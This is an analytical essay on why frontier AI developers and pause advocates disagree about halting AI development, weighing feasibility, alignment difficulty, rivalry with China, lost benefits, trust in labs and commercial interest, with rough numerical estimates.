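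Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, worried that a pause might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months, but the shutdown became permanent. An AI pause might be harder to lift, since nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions. The compute overhang would also grow every year, making a restart more frightening the longer the pause lasted.

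He expected enforcement to become harsher too. He thought 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million when he wrote, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, about three and a half halvings would bring prices back to where they started, which would take seven to ten years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people as well as data centres, and suppress research that anyone can now publish.

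Barnett did not oppose every pause. He was unsure about a brief one, and he agreed that even a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he didn't think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that it was.

Advocates say Belrose attacked a pause nobody was proposing. One complained in a comment on her essay that she described a temporary halt by a few countries. The advocates in the debate wanted a stopgap that would allow stronger international regulation, which Belrose said she supported. She replied that a stopgap is temporary by definition, and that she had separately argued that a global pause was very unlikely.

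As for tyranny, the 2025 draft treaty exempts small groups of chips, so most people would never meet an inspector. Countries have also banned human cloning without setting up a world government. But the draft already has governments track some researchers, and Barnett's argument is about a later time, when people can build dangerous AI without a large data centre. Advocates can answer him better if they plan to end the pause before then, as Plan A does in 2040. They can also point out that unrestricted AI might help a dictator, which Anthropic itself fears.

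Belrose and Barnett show that an informed person can oppose a pause that works, but neither worked at a frontier lab when they made these arguments, so they don't show that many builders share that view. An OpenAI employee who signed the July 2026 letter does seem to agree with Barnett, because he or she promised to fight a permanent pause.

### What would other explanations predict?

Feasibility has at least five rivals as an explanation of the split. Each predicts something that doubts about feasibility alone do not.

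| What might divide the two sides | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| How hard they think alignment is | Optimists reject even a pause that is certain to hold, and pessimists want builders to stop even if no pause is coming |
| How bad they think a Chinese lead would be | Builders insist on keeping America ahead even if China obeys every rule |
| How much they value AI's benefits | Support falls as the pause gets longer, however well everyone complies |
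| How much they trust their own lab | Builders resist outside control even if it binds all their rivals equally |
| Commercial interest | A company's support for a measure depends on what the measure would cost it |

### How hard do they think alignment is?

The case against stopping in segyges's *Against Doom and Pause AI* rests on optimism about alignment and doesn't depend on whether governments could agree. The essay collects the work of other writers, one of whom calls alignment for agents like today's language models "fairly straightforward" and gives ordinary research a good chance of solving it within ten years. Someone who believes that has little reason to want a pause, even one that would work well.

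Some pause advocates who have little hope of a treaty still disagree with frontier AI builders about more than feasibility. If feasibility were the whole disagreement, they should want careful people to stay in the race. But Bengio, who doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, wants safety-minded staff to leave the labs. Yudkowsky and Soares think it hardly matters how careful the winner is.

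Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the weakest part of Amodei's argument is that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which competence and moderate caution make the risk acceptable. He says Amodei has to believe it because nothing else could justify his strategy. Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, which encourages other companies to join both races. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even the most careful company's standards are far too low.

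He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, and that careless developers can make the risks much worse. His disagreement with Amodei is about systems that don't exist yet, so neither has decisive evidence.

The difficulty of alignment can also determine how much slowing down is enough. The second commenter on Hubinger's proposal suggested comparing two dates. Suppose that at current speeds dangerous AI is x years away, and the knowledge of how to align it is y years away. A policy multiplies the speed of capabilities research by c and the speed of safety research by s. Safety comes first if y/s is less than x/c, which means:

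s/c > y/x

Another commenter proposed specific numbers for Hubinger's idea. Labs would use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 15% for safety research that they make public, and 10% for outside safety researchers. The remaining 15% would cover everything else, including capabilities research, which seems to get about 50% now. The commenter expected capabilities to advance at perhaps half their current speed (c = 0.5) and the labs' own safety research to get two to four times as much compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, which is close to what Parrack estimated for the labs, safety research would go 1.4 to 2 times as fast (s), and s/c would be between 2.8 and 4.

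The law is enough if dangerous AI is two years away and alignment is five, because capabilities research then has to slow by a factor (y/x) of 2.5. If alignment is 20 years away, the factor is 10, and capabilities research would have to come much closer to a complete stop. Two people could agree that the law and a global treaty are equally feasible and still choose differently, because one thinks alignment will take five years and the other thinks 20.

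### Is the worry about China really a worry about cheating?

Amodei says he doesn't trust China, which is a reason to think a pause would fail. He also says authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a view about who should win. These claims are easy to confuse because both support the same policy as long as China might cheat.

What builders would offer China in return for compliance helps show whether they fear cheating or want America to stay ahead. A builder who feared only cheating could propose that Washington relax its chip controls once inspectors confirmed that China was complying, while one who wanted America to stay ahead would keep the controls regardless. Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation while keeping the export controls, which better fits wanting America to stay ahead. He could answer that the controls are insurance in case the agreement collapses. Gan's model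 gives him some support, since a follower with more chips can break out faster.

But attitudes to China don't neatly divide builders from their critics. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. From what he knows of them, he also supports the three bills Amodei recommends for restraining China. They disagree about whether Anthropic's way of building AI is safe.

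For others, China matters a great deal. The third commenter on Hubinger's proposal suspected that China's leaders were more cautious by nature than America's. The commenter also thought that if someone made AI obedient, a future controlled by the Chinese government might not be much worse than one controlled by the American government. That view removes one of the main arguments for building quickly, whatever the chances of a treaty.

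### How long a delay are the benefits worth avoiding?

Counting everyone who might ever live, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this treats the people alive today as replaceable, when many of them would die waiting for cures that AI could have found.

A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then cause as many expected deaths among people now alive as a 0.75-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. A two-year pause would save more of these people than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than 1.5 points. For a 30-year pause, the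 threshold is about 22.5 points.

For someone who shares Amodei's 25% estimate and his hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, lost cures are a poor reason to refuse a two-year pause that was certain to hold, but a serious reason to refuse a 30-year pause, which might cause nearly as many deaths as it could prevent. Someone who also puts a high value on faster economic growth would need a stronger case for either pause.

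The benefits of AI therefore probably explain little of the disagreement about a short pause, but a good deal of the disagreement about a halt that lasts until scientists agree superintelligence is safe.

### Who should decide how fast AI develops?

Builders may distrust other labs as much as they distrust China. One critic of Anthropic argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began largely because their founders worried that someone else would build general AI first and impose their own values on the world. A treaty with Beijing wouldn't settle which American company should lead when development resumes.

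The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that trust in their own lab is not builders' main reason. If it were, they should resist outside control even when it applies to everyone, but Amodei wants compulsory audits and speed limits, and Altman has accepted embedded evaluators. None of these measures has yet let an outsider stop a training run, so nobody has tested how builders would react to one that did.

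Some people trust governments even less than they trust the labs. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh its costs, especially if governments regulate badly. They worry about rules that put cautious labs at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies. If automated AI research became dangerous enough, they would want labs to move people and chips from the riskiest work into safety research and into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

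A perfectly verified treaty wouldn't remove that doubt, because a government can effectively enforce a bad rule. But Fist and colleagues also want governments and companies to pay for better verification, and warn that without it, pacing could turn into "a euphemism for pausing". They want to make a slowdown feasible even though they haven't yet decided whether one would be worthwhile.

### Does money explain it?

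Anthropic's seven co-founders share about $200 billion in company stock almost equally, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. Amodei has admitted that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes the pressure harder to bear (Fortune, 2025). A long pause would threaten the growth that investors are paying for.

Money can also be a reason to call for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its June report. A company with one of the best models might benefit financially from a coordinated pause, because it could keep selling that model while no rival was allowed to train a better one, and it would save the cost of training the next.

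Commercial interest could explain either supporting or opposing a pause, so it doesn't tell us much. It does predict that companies will choose less burdensome measures, which fits the labs' enthusiasm for evaluators and the shortness of Anthropic's 14-day wait. But a company that sincerely feared falling behind less careful rivals would make the same choices.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice. Amodei also says that he already believed the risks depend on how people build AI years before he founded the company. If so, his stake in Anthropic can't have created the belief, though it may make it harder to give up.

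### Do builders doubt a pause because they want to build?

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers are under too much pressure to distort their beliefs in favour of pushing the frontier. A builder who thought a good pause was achievable would have to ask whether she should be working for one instead, so it is more comfortable to conclude that a pause could never happen.

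The first commenter on Hubinger's proposal suspected that Anthropic justified its work by assuming a global stop was out of reach. About three employees had given confusing answers when asked why, and nobody in the discussion could name a careful published argument for that assumption. The third commenter agreed that it was mostly an assumption, but thought the burden of proof lay with the people proposing a stop. Another participant said that most people decide whether a pause is politically possible after thinking for five minutes or less, and wanted people on opposite sides to research the question together.

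Builders' actions are better evidence than their opinions, because opinions alone can't show whether they doubted a pause before joining a lab or only afterwards. People who doubt that a pause is possible are more likely to take a job at a lab, so labs would have many sceptics even if a salary had never changed anyone's mind. Pause advocates can deceive themselves too, since a person who badly wants AI to stop has a reason to find a treaty plausible.

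They could pay for verification research. Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. If each costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, doubling the field would take $25 million a year, one eight-thousandth of the value of the Anthropic co-founders' stock. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium in which government, industry and philanthropists would jointly fund and test the technology. A lab that wanted a pause but doubted that anyone could verify it would have good reason to join.

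They could also lobby for a treaty. In a discussion of *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a critic wrote that even if Anthropic had to stay in the race, it should ask governments to enforce a worldwide pause and try to agree with other labs to slow down. Anthropic has since done a milder version of both. Other critics think it lobbies differently in private. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses the company of lobbying against regulation and says its representatives aren't honest with officials about how dangerous the situation is. Samin is an opponent of the company, and Amodei's proposals for legislation in November 2026 suggest otherwise. But the three bills Amodei recommended on China would restrain that country, and none would start negotiations on a pause.

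A builder would reveal the most by naming the terms on which it would stop. Beyond his three conditions, Amodei hasn't said how long a pause could last, which other countries would have to join, or what chance inspectors would need to have of catching a cheat. He also hasn't said what evidence would convince Anthropic that AI can't be built safely.

A lab could set much more specific conditions for pausing. It might promise to stop training for two years if China's labs stopped too, and if inspectors had counted the chips in every known data centre above a certain size and had at least a 70% chance of catching a hidden project within six months. Negotiators would then know what to aim for, and researchers would know what to build. If governments met those terms and the lab kept training, that would show that feasibility had not been its real objection.
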